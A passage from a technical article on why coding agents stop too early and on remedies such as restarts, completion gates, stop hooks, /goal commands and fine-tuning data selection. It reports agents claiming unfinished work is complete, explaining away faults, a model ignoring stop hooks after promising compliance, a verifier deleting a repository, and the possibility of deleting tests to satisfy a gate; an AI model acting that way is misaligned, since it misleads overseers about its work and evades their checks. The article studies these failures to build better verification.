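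*When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) directly compares continuing a session with restarting. After GPT-6.1 Sol had spent 8.2 hours rebuilding a program called delta, the experimenters let the old session continue and, separately, started two fresh sessions on the same code. In the next hour, the old session made 55 comparisons with the original program, 52 of which concerned syntax highlighting, the one item still open in its notes. Its code passed 776 of the 949 hidden tests both before and after that hour. The fresh sessions checked 37 and 22 different features, compared with 6 for the old one, and their code began passing more tests within half an hour.

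In the old session, the agent had set itself a narrow target and stopped considering the rest of the job. This began before it compacted its context, so a bad summary was not the original cause. But on two other projects, where the old session was still making progress, a fresh one led by only about half a point early on. A restart is therefore most useful after the no-progress check fires, when the agent keeps returning to the same part of the job.

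When a harness restarts an agent, it must keep the work already done. *Continue or Restart?* (2026) examines harnesses that instead abandon a run that looks likely to fail and start again from nothing. Under a tight cap of 75,000 tokens, letting the first run continue solved more tasks at lower cost in all 56 configurations. With one pair of harness and model, continuing solved 28.7% of tasks, while restarting typically solved 20.7%. Most replacement runs had too few tokens left to finish.

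If work carries over from one pass to the next, each pass has to leave it in a usable state. In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026), every pass of a loop around Claude Opus 5 begins with the code and notes from the last commit, a saved version of the project. The agent reads the log of earlier passes, makes one change, tests it, records the result and commits. Anything uncommitted is lost. This suits a long job that divides into small pieces, but it works much less well for a change whose parts depend on each other, because leaving such a change half finished may be worse than not starting it.

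A loop also needs an overall limit. The supervisor in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) allows at most ten recoveries per run. After a crash or 30 minutes without activity, it starts a new conversation and prompts the agent to work out the situation from its files.

There is little evidence that the plain Ralph loop beats more elaborate ones. *LoopsBench* (2026) compared four systems, including a Ralph loop and the goal modes of Codex and Claude Code. The Ralph run solved 7.84% of long coding tasks, while the best system solved 24.11%. The systems differ in several ways, so the gap doesn't show that Ralph's fresh context is harmful.

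### What extra turns can supply

Extra turns help when the agent has ability it hasn't used. Given a longer deadline, Opus 5.5 designed a better aircraft than it usually did in four hours. Extra turns also help when each one brings new information that the agent can interpret. *GoldiBench* (2026) tests whether agents can apply the right amount of an effect in professional editing software. When agents had to use all four available rounds of comparing and adjusting, the pass rate on one level rose from 13% to 30% for Opus 5.5 and from 19% to 50% for GPT-6.1. The rate for twelve open models rose only from 5.6% to 8.2%, because they had trouble reading the difference between their image and the target.

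Extra turns can't restore a working environment, and they don't reliably give the agent a plan. In *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), automatic retries led to no successful operation in 101 cases where agents had lost their environment late in a run. In *BABA-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that act on behalf of medical patients, 71% of the incomplete runs ended when the agent declared itself finished with required work still open, mainly because it had not found a way to reach the goal. Two of the models could usually carry out a safe plan when given one.

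A misunderstood requirement is the hardest problem for a loop to fix, because the agent will spend the extra time working from the same misunderstanding. On one OWE-Bench task, which involved shortening a database script, Opus 5.5 stopped about an hour early because it believed it could gain little more. It had tested only the kinds of cases its program already handled. Another hour of the same tests would have confirmed that belief, and only a test on larger, unfamiliar data could have changed it.

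Across OWE-Bench, agents scored 18 points higher on the cases they could see than on the hidden ones. When Cole and colleagues gave finished runs the extra hour, some runs' scores on the hidden cases fell. In nearly nine out of ten of those runs, the score on the visible cases held steady or rose, so the agent had no sign that it was making its work worse.

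## Requiring proof of completion before the run may end

With a completion gate, the harness checks the work when the agent tries to stop and accepts the stop action only if the check passes. A loop without this check sends the agent back to work even when the work is finished.

A gate has four parts. Suppose the task is to add a button that exports a report as a CSV file.

1. A written list of requirements. The button appears on the report page, a name containing a comma stays in one column, and the existing tests still pass.
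2. Evidence for each requirement, such as the output of a test that exports the name "Smith, Jane".
3. A judge, which decides whether the evidence is good enough.
4. A message to the agent when it isn't. "The name 'Smith, Jane' takes up two columns" is far more useful than "not finished".

Even a perfect judge can't check a requirement that is missing from its list, and it also needs evidence in a form it can use. *Veritas* (2026) tests a harness in which an agent writes the verifier for a task. On SWE-bench, removing the step that tells this agent what evidence the verifier will receive raised the number of solutions left without a verdict from 15 to 46. The remaining verdicts were nearly as accurate as before. The verifier also used rules that the task didn't state. Removing them lowered its agreement score from 0.787 to 0.472 on a benchmark of dialogues but changed nothing on SWE-bench.

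A correct verdict can also rest on wrong evidence. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) reports one experiment in which all 122 verdicts were correct, yet 16 of the responses misreported facts. A harness should therefore log the evidence as well as the verdict.

### Feature lists

Anthropic focused on the list of requirements in a harness it described in November 2025. The harness relied on context resets, so each new agent had only the files and notes left by earlier agents. Once some features existed, a later agent would see that the project had made progress and declare the job done. It could compare the half-built application only with a short request, such as "build a clone of claude.ai".

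In the new harness, the first agent expanded the request into a file of more than 200 features and marked every one as failing. An entry looked roughly like this invented one:

```
{
  "description": "A user can rename a saved conversation",
  "steps": ["Open the sidebar", "Choose Rename",
            "Type a new name", "Reload and check the name"],
  "passes": false
}
```

A later agent can check whether the job is done by looking for entries still marked "false". The steps also matter because they describe what a user does. JR Academy, a training company, recommends an unchangeable list of such end-to-end features because unit tests can pass even when a user can't get through the application.

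However, the agent that does the work also changes its own entries to "true", so the list makes the agent less likely to forget a task but doesn't make the check for completion any stricter. The list can also omit something the user wanted, and every later agent will then omit it too.

### Three kinds of judge

| Judge | Cost | Coverage | Characteristic error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent itself | Another pass over a long conversation | Every requirement the agent has understood | Repeats its own misreading, or explains a warning away |
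| A fixed script | The time the tests take | Only what somebody wrote a test for | Accepts faults that no test covers |
| A second model | From one short call to many times the cost of the work | Anything it can read or try out | Notices a fault and then excuses it |

Having the agent judge its own work is the easiest check to add, but also the least independent. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) reviews all 45 tasks that Kimi K3 failed on Terminal-Bench 4, a benchmark of command-line tasks, and concludes that the harness lacked a reliable way to verify completion. In three of those runs, the agent noticed a discrepancy during its own checks but attributed it to a defect in its test setup, a fix it had already applied or behaviour that existed before it began, and then stopped. If asked to check again, such an agent may just repeat the same explanation.

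A script's result doesn't depend on what the agent claims, but it is only as reliable as the script's tests. Ninety-three engineers vetted the tasks in SWE-bench Verified by hand, and *UTBoost* (2025) still found 26 tasks with insufficient tests. According to *Rebuild Dossier* (2026), UTBoost's stronger tests exposed 345 patches wrongly labelled as passing across Verified and another version of SWE-bench.

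A second model can check requirements that no test covers. Anthropic's 2026 harness uses the most thorough form of this check, an evaluator agent that tries out the finished program.

### Anthropic's evaluator agent

The harness has three agents. A planner expands a short request into a specification, a generator writes the code, and an evaluator opens the application in a browser and clicks through it as a user would. In the first version, the generator worked in stages. Before each stage, it agreed with the evaluator on a contract defining "done" and how to test it. One stage, the level editor of a game-making program, had 27 criteria. The evaluator also graded each stage on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality, and the stage failed if any score was below the threshold.

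Anthropic compared this harness with a single agent on the same one-sentence request, using Claude Opus 4.5 in both. The single agent's game maker looked fine at first, but the characters in the game did not respond to the controls. The harness produced a playable game, although a wall in one level was too high to jump. The harness cost more than 20 times as much. The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the evaluator, because it was only one pair of runs and the harness also had a planner, which expanded the request into 16 features over ten stages.

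The feedback from a later run is more direct evidence. In that run, which used Opus 4.6, the evaluator tested a music program after the generator had finished building it. It reported that the program lacked two features the specification required, draggable clips on the timeline and control panels for the instruments. In the second round, it found that the record button switched on and off without capturing any sound. The generator had left parts of the program as stubs, and the gate required it to go back and implement them. The whole run took about four hours and cost $124.

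Anthropic concludes that an evaluator is worth the overhead only when a task is beyond what the model can do reliably alone. Opus 4.6 could reliably do more alone than Opus 4.5.

### Stop hooks that run the tests

When a script can judge the work, the gate can be very small. The following stop hook for Claude Code runs a project's tests whenever the model tries to end its turn:

```
#!/bin/sh
if ! npm test > /tmp/test.log 2>&1; then
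    echo "The test suite fails. Last lines of output:" >&2
    tail -n 20 /tmp/test.log >&2
    exit 2
fi
exit 0
```

Exit code 2 blocks the stop, and Claude Code passes the error text to the model. Because the script runs the tests itself, the agent can't satisfy it by claiming that they pass. The agent could still satisfy the script by deleting a test, so a more careful script would also compare the test files with a protected copy.

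Vanik's phrase-matching hook was a different kind of gate. It judged how the agent talked about stopping and never looked at the code.

### The /goal commands in Claude Code and Codex

Writing a script for every task is tedious, and both Anthropic and OpenAI now offer a command that takes a condition in ordinary language. Claude Code's /goal arrived in version 2.1.139, which Inventive HQ dates to 11 May 2026. A user might type:

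```
/goal npm test exits 0 and no file under tests/ has changed
```

Anthropic's documentation page *Keep Claude working toward a goal* describes the command as a wrapper around a stop hook that uses a model as its judge. After each turn, Claude Code sends the condition and the conversation to a small, fast model, Haiku by default. The model decides whether the condition is met, not yet met or impossible to meet, and gives a short reason. If the condition isn't yet met, the agent starts another turn with that reason as guidance.

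The evaluator can't run commands or open files, so it judges only what the conversation shows. This makes it inexpensive to run, and it is why Anthropic advises naming a check whose output will appear in the conversation, such as a test result. The evaluator should catch the agents in Multi-step SWE that listed their own unfinished work and stopped anyway. It is much less likely to catch the larger group that reported the work complete without noticing a fault.

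The command also handles the mistake in the solar-forecast run, where the agent ended its turn while its job was still running. If background work is unfinished when a turn ends, Anthropic's harness postpones the evaluation and later gives the agent the result as a new turn.

Codex gained its own /goal in version 0.128.0, and gihyo.jp (2026) reports that it became generally available on 21 May. The goal text serves as both the first prompt and the completion criteria, according to OpenAI's *Prompting*. The main difference is that in Codex, the model doing the work marks its own goal complete. OpenAI's guide *Using Goals in Codex* requires the model to first compare the objective with concrete evidence, such as files, test results and benchmark output. The tool's instructions, as copied on the Chinese developer site CSDN, allow the model to mark a goal complete only when "no required work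 remains".

Sean Brownell of the software company Sprinklr told VentureBeat that "you can't trust a model to judge its own homework". His argument favours Claude Code's use of a separate evaluator. But that evaluator depends on what the working model shows it, whereas the Codex agent, which judges its own work, can open any file to check. No direct comparison of the two on the same tasks appears to be public.

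How well either command works depends a lot on the condition. OpenAI's guide contrasts the vague goal "improve performance" with a specific one, which is to get under 120 milliseconds on a named benchmark while the correctness tests still pass. A drop from 180 to 135 milliseconds would be an improvement but wouldn't meet the second goal. Trail of Bits' *How we use /goal to find bugs in Patch the Planet* (2026) recommends writing down what does not count as done. The security firm's agents had more than once returned "no bugs found", which the firm now treats as an intermediate result. It also gives each agent a single outcome, because goals that asked for both bugs and high test coverage led agents to work unevenly on the two.

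### Separating the gate from other changes

The best-known figure for a completion gate comes from LangChain, which makes tools for building agents. *Improving Deep Agents with harness engineering* (Trivedy, 2026) reports that the company's coding agent rose from 52.8% to 66.5% on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a gain of about 12 tasks, with the same model. The agent had most often failed by writing a solution, rereading the code, deciding that it looked right and stopping. The new harness intercepts the agent before it exits and reminds it to verify its work against the task.

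That checklist was one of many changes. LangChain also rewrote the system prompt to stress testing, told the agent that automated tests would measure its work, gave it a map of its directories, and added warnings about time and about editing one file repeatedly. It also changed the reasoning settings. The highest setting throughout scored 53.9% and the next one down scored 63.6%, so that choice alone could move the score by almost ten points. Trivedy gives no result for the harness with only the checklist removed. The developers also chose their changes by studying failures on the same benchmark, which may have made the gain larger than it would be on new tasks.

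*Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) comes much closer to isolating the gate's effect. It tested 17 ways of adding verification to seven coding models, changing little else. Some designs rejected the agent's attempt to finish and told it to continue, with no separate judge. In others, a critic running Qwen3.7-Plus started with a fresh context, inspected and tested the work, and sent its findings to the agent. The table gives average changes in percentage points and the cost relative to a run without added verification.

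| Design | Terminal-Bench | Cost | SWE-bench Verified | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to verify, in the system prompt | +3.3 | 1.08× | +3.9 | 0.94× |
| Reject completion (3 versions) | +2.1 to +6.0 | 1.60–1.76× | +4.1 to +6.2 | 1.48–1.56× |
| Separate critic (4 versions) | +5.9 to +9.5 | 1.13–1.25× | +3.9 to +6.6 | 1.00–1.04× |

The rejecting designs are close to forced continuation, so comparing them with the critics gives a rough idea of what a judge adds. On Terminal-Bench, the critics gained an average of 7.7 points and the rejecting designs 4.0. On SWE-bench Verified, the average gains were almost equal, at 5.4 and 5.2, but much of the critics' gain came from one model, Kimi K2.7 Code. Without it, the critics averaged 3.5 points and the rejecting designs 6.0. The main reason to use a critic on short repairs is therefore that it costs less.

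Adding a second model as a critic costs less than ordering the agent to keep going, even though Zhang and colleagues include the critic and the revisions in the cost. The critic starts without the agent's long conversation, and a specific finding probably leads to less aimless work than an order to continue.

These averages are rough. For most models, the results differ by multiples of about 1.2 points, which implies only about 28 tasks per benchmark with three attempts at each. Some of the gain may also come from the help of a second model, the critic, rather than from withholding permission to stop.

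Timing also mattered. One design that rejected premature attempts to finish gained 2.1 points on Terminal-Bench, while a version that stepped in early enough to leave time for repairs gained 6.0.

### How much to trust accepted work

Some of the work that passes a gate will still be wrong. The share depends on the judge and also on how good the work was to begin with. If p is the share of submitted work that is correct, a the share of correct work the judge accepts, and b the share of wrong work it accepts, then:

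share of accepted work that is correct = p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

Suppose half of the agent's submissions are correct, and the judge accepts 95% of the correct ones and 20% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 submissions, the judge accepts 47.5 correct ones and 10 wrong ones, so 83% of the accepted work is correct. The table adds two less favourable cases. All the numbers are invented.

| Case | Correct and accepted | Wrong and accepted | Accepted work that is correct |
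|---|---|---|---|
| Half the work is correct | 47.5 | 10 | 83% |
| The agent learns to please the judge, and 60% of wrong work passes | 47.5 | 30 | 61% |
| Only 10% of the work is correct, with the original judge | 9.5 | 18 | 35% |

The judge is as good in the last case as in the first, but most of what it accepts there is wrong. A gate tuned on easy tasks can therefore mislead developers on hard ones, where they most want a gate.

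The table covers a single submission, but a real gate sends rejected work back and judges it again. If an agent resubmits wrong work unchanged and the judge's errors are independent each time, the chance that the work is accepted within three attempts is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. The share of accepted work that is correct then drops from 83% to 67%. Real judges tend to repeat their errors, so the decline would usually be slower, but a harness should still refuse unchanged resubmissions.

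The gate sends work back so that the agent will repair it. If the agent does, p rises with each round and the gate becomes more trustworthy. The calculation applies when the agent only tries to get the judge's approval without repairing the work.

### Weak tests and lenient judges

Tests written by the agent are a convenient gate, and *SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides good evidence of how they perform. The study had 12 combinations of model and harness write tests for 619 issues, then ran those tests on 82,579 coding-agent patches whose correctness was known from the official tests. The last column below applies the formula to three of the results, assuming that half of the submitted patches are correct.

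| Author of the tests | Correct patches accepted | Wrong patches rejected | Accepted work that is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50% | 89% | at least 81% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 67% | 86% | at least 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76% | 74% | at least 75% |

Two of these catch about as much wrong work as the hypothetical judge, but they reject far more correct work. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests would reject half of all correct patches, and the agent could then break those patches with unnecessary edits. The same tests judged every patch correctly on only 9.21% of the issues, which was still the best result of any combination.

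One of these tests concerned a web server that couldn't start when given several network addresses. It failed on the faulty code and passed on the official fix, as a good test should. But it didn't check the order of the addresses, which the official tests do, and it required an error for an empty setting. Lu and colleagues point out that the issue specified neither behaviour, so some of these disagreements reflect a vague request more than a bad test.

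An agent testing its own patch would probably do worse than the table suggests, because any misunderstanding would affect both the patch and the test. The obvious remedy is to have someone else write the tests from the requirements before the code exists. *Rebuild Dossier* adds a mutation check, deliberately breaking the code to see whether the tests fail. Checks should also run on a copy of the work. In one run by Zhang and colleagues, Qwen3.7-Max deleted a repository to prepare for another test, lost a script the task required and failed. It had passed the same task without the instruction to verify.

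A second model that is too lenient needs a different remedy. Anthropic's evaluator was at first a poor tester. It would find a real fault, dismiss it as minor and approve the work, and it rarely tried unusual cases. Over several rounds, its developer read the logs for verdicts a person would have disagreed with and changed the evaluator's prompt. The evaluator still missed bugs in deeply nested features. Anthropic reports no acceptance rates, but anyone can estimate them by giving the evaluator work that hidden tests have already marked right or wrong. Repeating this periodically would show whether the agent has learned to get incorrect work approved.

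### Faulty hooks and ignored ones

A hook with a bug can block correct work indefinitely. Mensch, in *Cap your AI assistant's retry storms before the gate becomes the problem*, describes hooks that misread the age of a file or checked it while the agent was still writing it. The agent kept trying to stop, and the hook kept blocking it for a reason that was no longer true. Since version 2.1.147, Claude Code ends the turn with a warning after eight consecutive blocks. *Mixture of Self-Improving Branches For Agent Harness Optimization* (2026) describes a simpler gate that requests verification once and accepts the next attempt to stop. This gate can't cause a loop, but an agent can get past it without verifying anything by trying to stop a second time.

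In April 2026, LatencyKills reported in *Tell HN* that Claude 4.7 was ignoring stop hooks. The hook was meant to prevent the model from stopping if the source code had changed and no tests had run since. The model produced an apology and a promise to obey the hook, then ignored it again a few turns later.

Commenters on Hacker News suspected the script. One said it ended with exit code 0 instead of 2, and another said its output wasn't valid JSON, the data format Claude Code expects. The second objection looks stronger, since the message as posted contains raw line breaks inside a quoted string, which JSON forbids. But the model's replies referred to the hook's requirements, so some of the text had apparently reached it. Another user found that Opus had started ignoring hooks that the 4.6 models followed. Another suggested that the model treats the hook's message like text from an untrusted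 web page, which it is trained not to obey. A member of the Claude Code team asked for a recorded session, and the thread ends without a diagnosis. The model's own explanation, that it had put "wrapping up" first, is not good evidence of the cause.

A developer can avoid most of this uncertainty by triggering the hook with a failing test and confirming in the log that Claude Code blocked the stop. It also helps if the hook runs the tests itself, as the script above does, instead of only prompting the model to run them, as LatencyKills' version did. Even a working hook can only block the end of the turn, not make the agent do anything, and after eight blocked attempts Claude Code ends the turn anyway. The harness should record such a run as having failed the gate, so that nobody mistakes it for finished work.

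## Training the model on chosen records of complete work

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) changes the model itself, whereas loops and gates only override its decision to stop. A developer collects trajectories of completed tasks, usually from a strong model (the teacher), and trains another model (the student) to reproduce them. Fu suggests better data of this kind as a remedy for early stopping. Several groups have published large sets of trajectories, but they mainly wanted to raise solve rates, and few checked how their students' runs ended.

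### What the student learns from a trajectory

SFT treats a trajectory as one long text and trains the student to predict it token by token. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce this loss:

loss = − Σ m_t log P(y_t | y_1, …, y_(t−1)) / Σ m_t

Here y_t is the token at position t, and P is the probability the student assigns to it given all earlier tokens. The mask m_t is 1 for tokens the student is trained to produce and 0 for tokens used only as context.

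Developers set the mask in different ways. *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO* (2026) masks tool output, so that the student learns to act and not to predict what a test runner will print. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also masks turns in which the agent's badly formatted command caused an error. *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (Sandha, Bansal and Sundararajan, 2026) masks the most. It applies this loss only to the end of the reasoning, the tool call and the end-of-turn marker, which make up fewer than 6% of the tokens in its data. A separate penalty keeps the student's reasoning close to the original model's.

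The loss normally includes the stop action, so the student learns to stop the same way it learns to edit a file. A 50-step trajectory contains one stop and 49 decisions to continue. Training makes the student more likely to stop when the record so far resembles the one at which the teacher stopped, and less likely to stop when it resembles those at which the teacher continued.

The student never sees the hidden tests, so it can only learn the signs that usually come before a stop in the records, such as a passing test followed by a summary. These signs mean the work is done if the teacher tests its work carefully, but a student that writes weaker tests can produce them with the work half finished.

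### A constant chance of stopping

Small changes in an agent's chance of stopping at each step matter on long tasks because their effect compounds. In a simple model where that chance is always p, the share of runs still going after n steps is (1 − p)^n.

| Chance of stopping at each step | Average length | Runs that pass step 50 | Runs that pass step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50 steps | 36% | 2% |
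| 1% | 100 steps | 61% | 13% |
| 0.5% | 200 steps | 78% | 37% |

Halving the chance that an agent stops at any given step from 2% to 1% multiplies the share of runs that pass step 50 by about 1.7, and the share that pass step 200 by more than 7. For 90% of runs to pass step 200, the chance of stopping at each step would have to be about 0.05%.

If a student model learned only a constant chance of stopping at each step, the value that best fits its training data would be one divided by the average number of steps per example. The successful runs in Together AI's *CoderForge-Preview* (2026), a large public dataset, average about 52 steps, which gives a chance of 1.9%. On a task that needs 200 steps, such a student would almost always stop too soon.

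An agent's chance of stopping varies during a run. In the very long runs by Kang and colleagues, DeepSeek tried to stop much more often as the run went on. The chance also depends on what the record shows, because the model reads it before each step. An agent that has just received a compiler error will rarely stop, while one that has just passed a test or finished a stage often will. A student trained on 50-step examples can therefore still work for 200 steps if the record keeps showing unfinished work.

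The aim of training is to make the model less likely to stop while work remains, but still likely to stop once the work is done. If training made stopping less likely in both cases, it would also lengthen runs that are already correct.

### Choosing the trajectories

A developer could use SFT against early stopping as follows.

1. Choose tasks that take many steps. Set some of the longest aside for testing, preferably from codebases that appear nowhere in the training data.
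2. Have a strong model attempt each of the other tasks several times.
3. Keep the runs that pass hidden tests and in which the agent chose to stop.
4. Remove runs in which the agent stopped after a shallow check of its own work.
5. Keep runs in which the agent made a mistake and recovered.
6. Balance the lengths, so that short runs don't supply nearly all the examples of stopping.
7. Train the student, then repeat the resume test on the tasks set aside and compare the result with the untrained model's.

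Public datasets offer little material for the first step. Together AI capped its runs at 100 steps, *SERA* (Shen, Tormoen and colleagues, 2026) at 115, and *SWE-Next* (Liang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) at 40, so none of these datasets can show an agent deciding to continue at step 150. Most of the tasks are also single bug fixes, which have little an agent could leave undone.

Making several attempts at each task helps keep the harder tasks in the data. On one of Together AI's three sources, the teacher solved 62.9% of tasks in a single attempt and 80.3% in at least one of eight attempts.

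Shallow self-checks are harder to filter out. During data collection, Liang and colleagues blocked submissions until the agent had changed some code and run at least one test command. The teacher ran a test command in 97.6% of its successful runs, but also in 86.0% of its failed ones. The rule evidently does little to separate finished from unfinished work, and a test as trivial as Fu's empty-list example would satisfy it.

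A stricter filter could run the agent's own tests on wrong patches from failed attempts at the same task. If the tests also pass on those patches, they were too weak to justify stopping, and the developer can drop the run. Together AI's collection includes about 103,000 failed runs that could supply such patches. The filter would have to allow for tests that fail on other patches only because those patches use different function names.

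To include recoveries, Liang and colleagues kept successful records in which at least one test failed before the final repair, as well as those in which every readable earlier test result was a pass. Without the records containing failures, the student model's training data would include few cases in which a failed test leads to more work. The mistake can stay in the record with its tokens masked, so that it remains in the student's context but the student is trained to produce only the recovery. Masking seems to matter little for solve rates. *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) compared a version of masking with plain filtering and found gains of 0 to 1 percentage points.

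Balancing long and short trajectories by token count can mislead, because a long trajectory has many tokens but only one ending. In Sandha and colleagues' data, 188 long trajectories supply 51% of the action tokens, while 969 shorter ones supply 27%. If every trajectory contributed its ending once, the shorter group would supply about five times as many examples of stopping. Counting endings therefore gives a better idea of what the student learns about when to stop.

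### Bad steps in runs that pass

Tests check only the final patch, not how the agent reached it. *From Patches to Trajectories* examined runs that a plain test filter would keep, produced by two teacher models on SWE-Gym, a set of Python issues. In 7.6% of one teacher's passing runs and 9.3% of the other's, the agent used up its 100 steps without finishing normally. These runs contain no stop action, and their patches happened to be right when the steps ran out.

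The filter also removes the hardest tasks. The teacher never produced a passing patch on 70% and 65% of the tasks, so those tasks contributed no examples. Persistence probably matters most on these tasks.

The paper's own method, P2T, uses the official fix to build better runs. A language model first turns the fix into a graph of facts that any solver would have to establish and milestones it would have to reach, such as reproducing the bug, finding its cause, editing the code and validating the edit. P2T then assembles a run in segments of ten steps. It samples several continuations from a teacher model that can't see the fix, and may rewrite one step to lead towards the next milestone. It discards the rewritten step if it mentions anything the run has not yet revealed. The finished run must pass the tests.

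In one experiment, the researchers switched off that last check on rewritten steps. The runs used for training still ended in passing patches, but the student's solve rate on SWE-bench Verified fell from 50.4% to 43.2%. This is good evidence that unsupported steps in successful runs damage the student. A completion claim without evidence is also an unsupported step, so the student may well learn to make such claims in the same way, though the experiment didn't count them.

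### How selecting short runs can teach early stopping

Shorter runs cost less, and in several datasets they are also better. Together AI's failed runs were 18–28% longer than its successful ones, and the company trained only on successful runs, partly to make the student model concise. The company reports that this filter reduced the average run from about 57 steps to 52.

P2T selects for shortness directly. Among the candidate segments, it chooses the one that solves

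minimise Len(s) subject to Eff(s) ≥ η

where Len(s) is the length of segment s, Eff(s) measures its progress through the graph, and η is the minimum progress required. The danger lies in what Eff leaves out. Suppose two runs end in the same correct patch. In one, the agent edits the code and submits after 20 steps. In the other, it also runs the full test suite, tries an edge case and submits after 35. If Eff measures only progress towards the patch, the rule picks the first run, and the student learns to stop straight after editing.

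P2T has some protection against this because its graph includes validation. When the researchers replaced the shortest segment with a random one of equal progress, the training runs grew from 72.5 to 77.8 steps and the student's solve rate fell from 50.4% to 48.8%. This gives no sign that shorter runs harm the student, but the evidence is weak because the evaluation used one run per task, and Shen and colleagues found a typical standard deviation of 1.2 points between repeated evaluations of coding agents.

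The student also inherited the shorter style, with runs 10.3% shorter than those of a student trained on ordinary passing runs. However, this comparison includes only tasks the agents solved, and premature stops occur among the tasks they failed. The student could therefore have wasted fewer steps on easy tasks but also given up sooner on hard ones.

Trimming completed runs is even riskier. Cim and colleagues found that agents often keep working after their first correct patch. If a developer cut those extra steps from the training data, the trimmed runs would show an agent that stops immediately after editing, and the student model would learn to skip its final checks.

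### What the datasets found

CoderForge-Preview is the simplest of the named datasets. Together AI generated 258,134 trajectories by having Qwen3-Coder-480B attempt 51,201 tasks, then kept the 155,144 that passed the tests. It prompted the agent to work through eight phases, ending with a final review in which the agent should revise until all tests passed. Together AI warns that models trained on the dataset may do worse with other prompts or harnesses, so any persistence they learned may depend on that prompt.

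SWE-Next takes its tasks from merged code changes that made at least one failing test pass and broke none. Liang and colleagues selected 3,693 of the 8,454 trajectories they generated. To check that the gain didn't come from stronger teachers, they trained the same 7B student on 400 successful runs from SWE-Next tasks and on 400 from an earlier dataset, using the same teacher for both. The student solved 8.2% of SWE-bench Verified after training on the SWE-Next runs and 7.8% after training on the earlier ones, a difference of two tasks in 500. Liang and colleagues did not report a comparison with and without the submission gate.

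Shen and colleagues, most of them at the Allen Institute for AI, questioned whether the filter needs tests at all. They told a teacher that there was a certain type of bug near a randomly chosen function and let it make a change. The teacher then described the change as a request, and in a second run it tried to reproduce the change from that description alone. "Soft verification" scores the second patch P₂ by the share of lines from the first patch P₁ that it contains:

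r = |P₂ ∩ P₁| / |P₁|

In experiments with up to 7,400 trajectories, student models trained on runs with r = 0 did about as well as those trained on runs with r = 1. Shen and colleagues suggest that even an incorrect run teaches useful skills, such as turning an intention into an edit. The differences between thresholds were not statistically significant, but the p-value (0.066) is too close to the usual limit of 0.05 to show that verification makes no difference.

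Dropping verification on this evidence would be unwise when the aim is to prevent early stopping. An unverified run may stop too early, and the student would learn to do the same along with the useful skills. A possible compromise is to train on unverified runs with the stop action masked.

The SWE-bench Verified solve rates below come from different student models and test conditions, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

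| Source | Student | After training | Comparison | Evidence on how runs ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Together AI | 32B | 59.4% | Untrained, reported as 23.0% lower | None |
| Liang and colleagues | 14B | 30.0% | 26.8% with an earlier dataset | For the teacher's failed runs only |
| Shen and colleagues | 32B | 49.5% | 24.4% untrained | None |
| *From Patches to Trajectories* | 32B | 50.4% | 39.6% with ordinary passing runs | Length of solved runs |
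| Sandha and colleagues | 120B | 72.3% | 71.1% untrained | Wrong answers submitted as complete |

SWE-Next reports that 78.4% of the teacher's failed runs reached the finish action and that 87.4% ended by hitting the step limit. Taken literally, at least 65% of the failed runs did both, so the figures don't show how many of these runs the teacher itself ended.

Sandha and colleagues at Abacus.AI come closest to measuring the problem. In their 1,590 successful trajectories, the agent explores first, usually tests before submitting, and ends with the correct command. The trained model submitted wrong answers as complete less often than the original, and its score on Terminal-Bench rose from 63.3% to 69.1% in the same harness. However, the company was evaluating its own model, and the drop in wrong submissions could come from better work as well as from later stopping. The gain on NL2Repo-Bench,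 where agents build whole libraries, was only 2 points, with one run for each model.

The researchers also trained a second version on the same examples in the same order, but it submitted wrong answers about as often as the original model. Training produced a small set of weight changes, which the researchers added to the model's stored weights. Rounding to the storage format removed about two thirds of the change in both versions. Only the first version's training had computed the loss on the rounded weights, so it improved the part of the change that survived. The second version loaded and ran without errors, but it scored 63.5% on Terminal-Bench, almost the same as the original model. The resume test should therefore use the model in the exact form that people will run.

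### Experiments that left out the ending

An experiment by Shen and colleagues comes close to testing whether examples of stopping matter. Their student model could read only 32,000 tokens, so they had to cut longer trajectories. They trained it on three sets of 3,000 trajectories and repeated each evaluation with three random seeds.

| Training runs | Solve rate |
|---|---|
| Complete runs that fit | 40.6% |
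| Runs slightly too long, with the end cut off | 43.0% |
| Randomly chosen long runs, with the end cut off | 37.5% |

The best student model was trained only on runs cut off before submission. Shen and colleagues suspect that longer runs come from harder tasks and that the last steps are mostly routine submission work. The student could presumably still submit because the original model already could. The result was unstable, since a different cut worked best for one of the three seeds.

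*The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) reports a similar result. It compared a student that learned only from file edits and writes with one that learned from every action. The first student did better on 26 groups of tasks, worse on 11 and the same on 9. A stop action is neither an edit nor a write, so this student apparently had no training on stopping. But its lead over the untrained model was not statistically significant.

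Both results suggest that a student's solve rate can rise without any examples of when to stop, so a higher solve rate is poor evidence that the student has become better at judging when to stop. A cleaner experiment would train two students on identical complete runs, mask only the stop action for one of them, and give both the resume test.

Counts of empty patches, where a run ends without any code change, are not a substitute for that test, because an agent may have submitted nothing because it was unable to make an edit rather than because it stopped too early. *CODESTRUCT* (2026) found that such runs typically followed repeated invalid edits, parsing failures or loops of tool calls. With no training, a new editing interface cut empty patches from 233 to 36 for GPT-5-nano, and the model's solve rate rose by 20.8 points. For Qwen3-8B, empty patches fell from 179 to 138 with no gain in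 accuracy.

### States the teacher never reached

SFT has a weakness, called covariate shift, that better selection can't remove. The student learns what to do in the situations the teacher got into, but in use its own actions lead it into others.

Suppose the student makes a mistake at 1% of steps. If it recovers at once, a run of 200 steps contains 2 bad steps on average. If its first mistake leads to unfamiliar situations where every later step is also bad, the average is 114. For a run of 50 steps, the two figures are 0.5 and 11. In the worst case, the total error from imitation grows with the square of the run's length.

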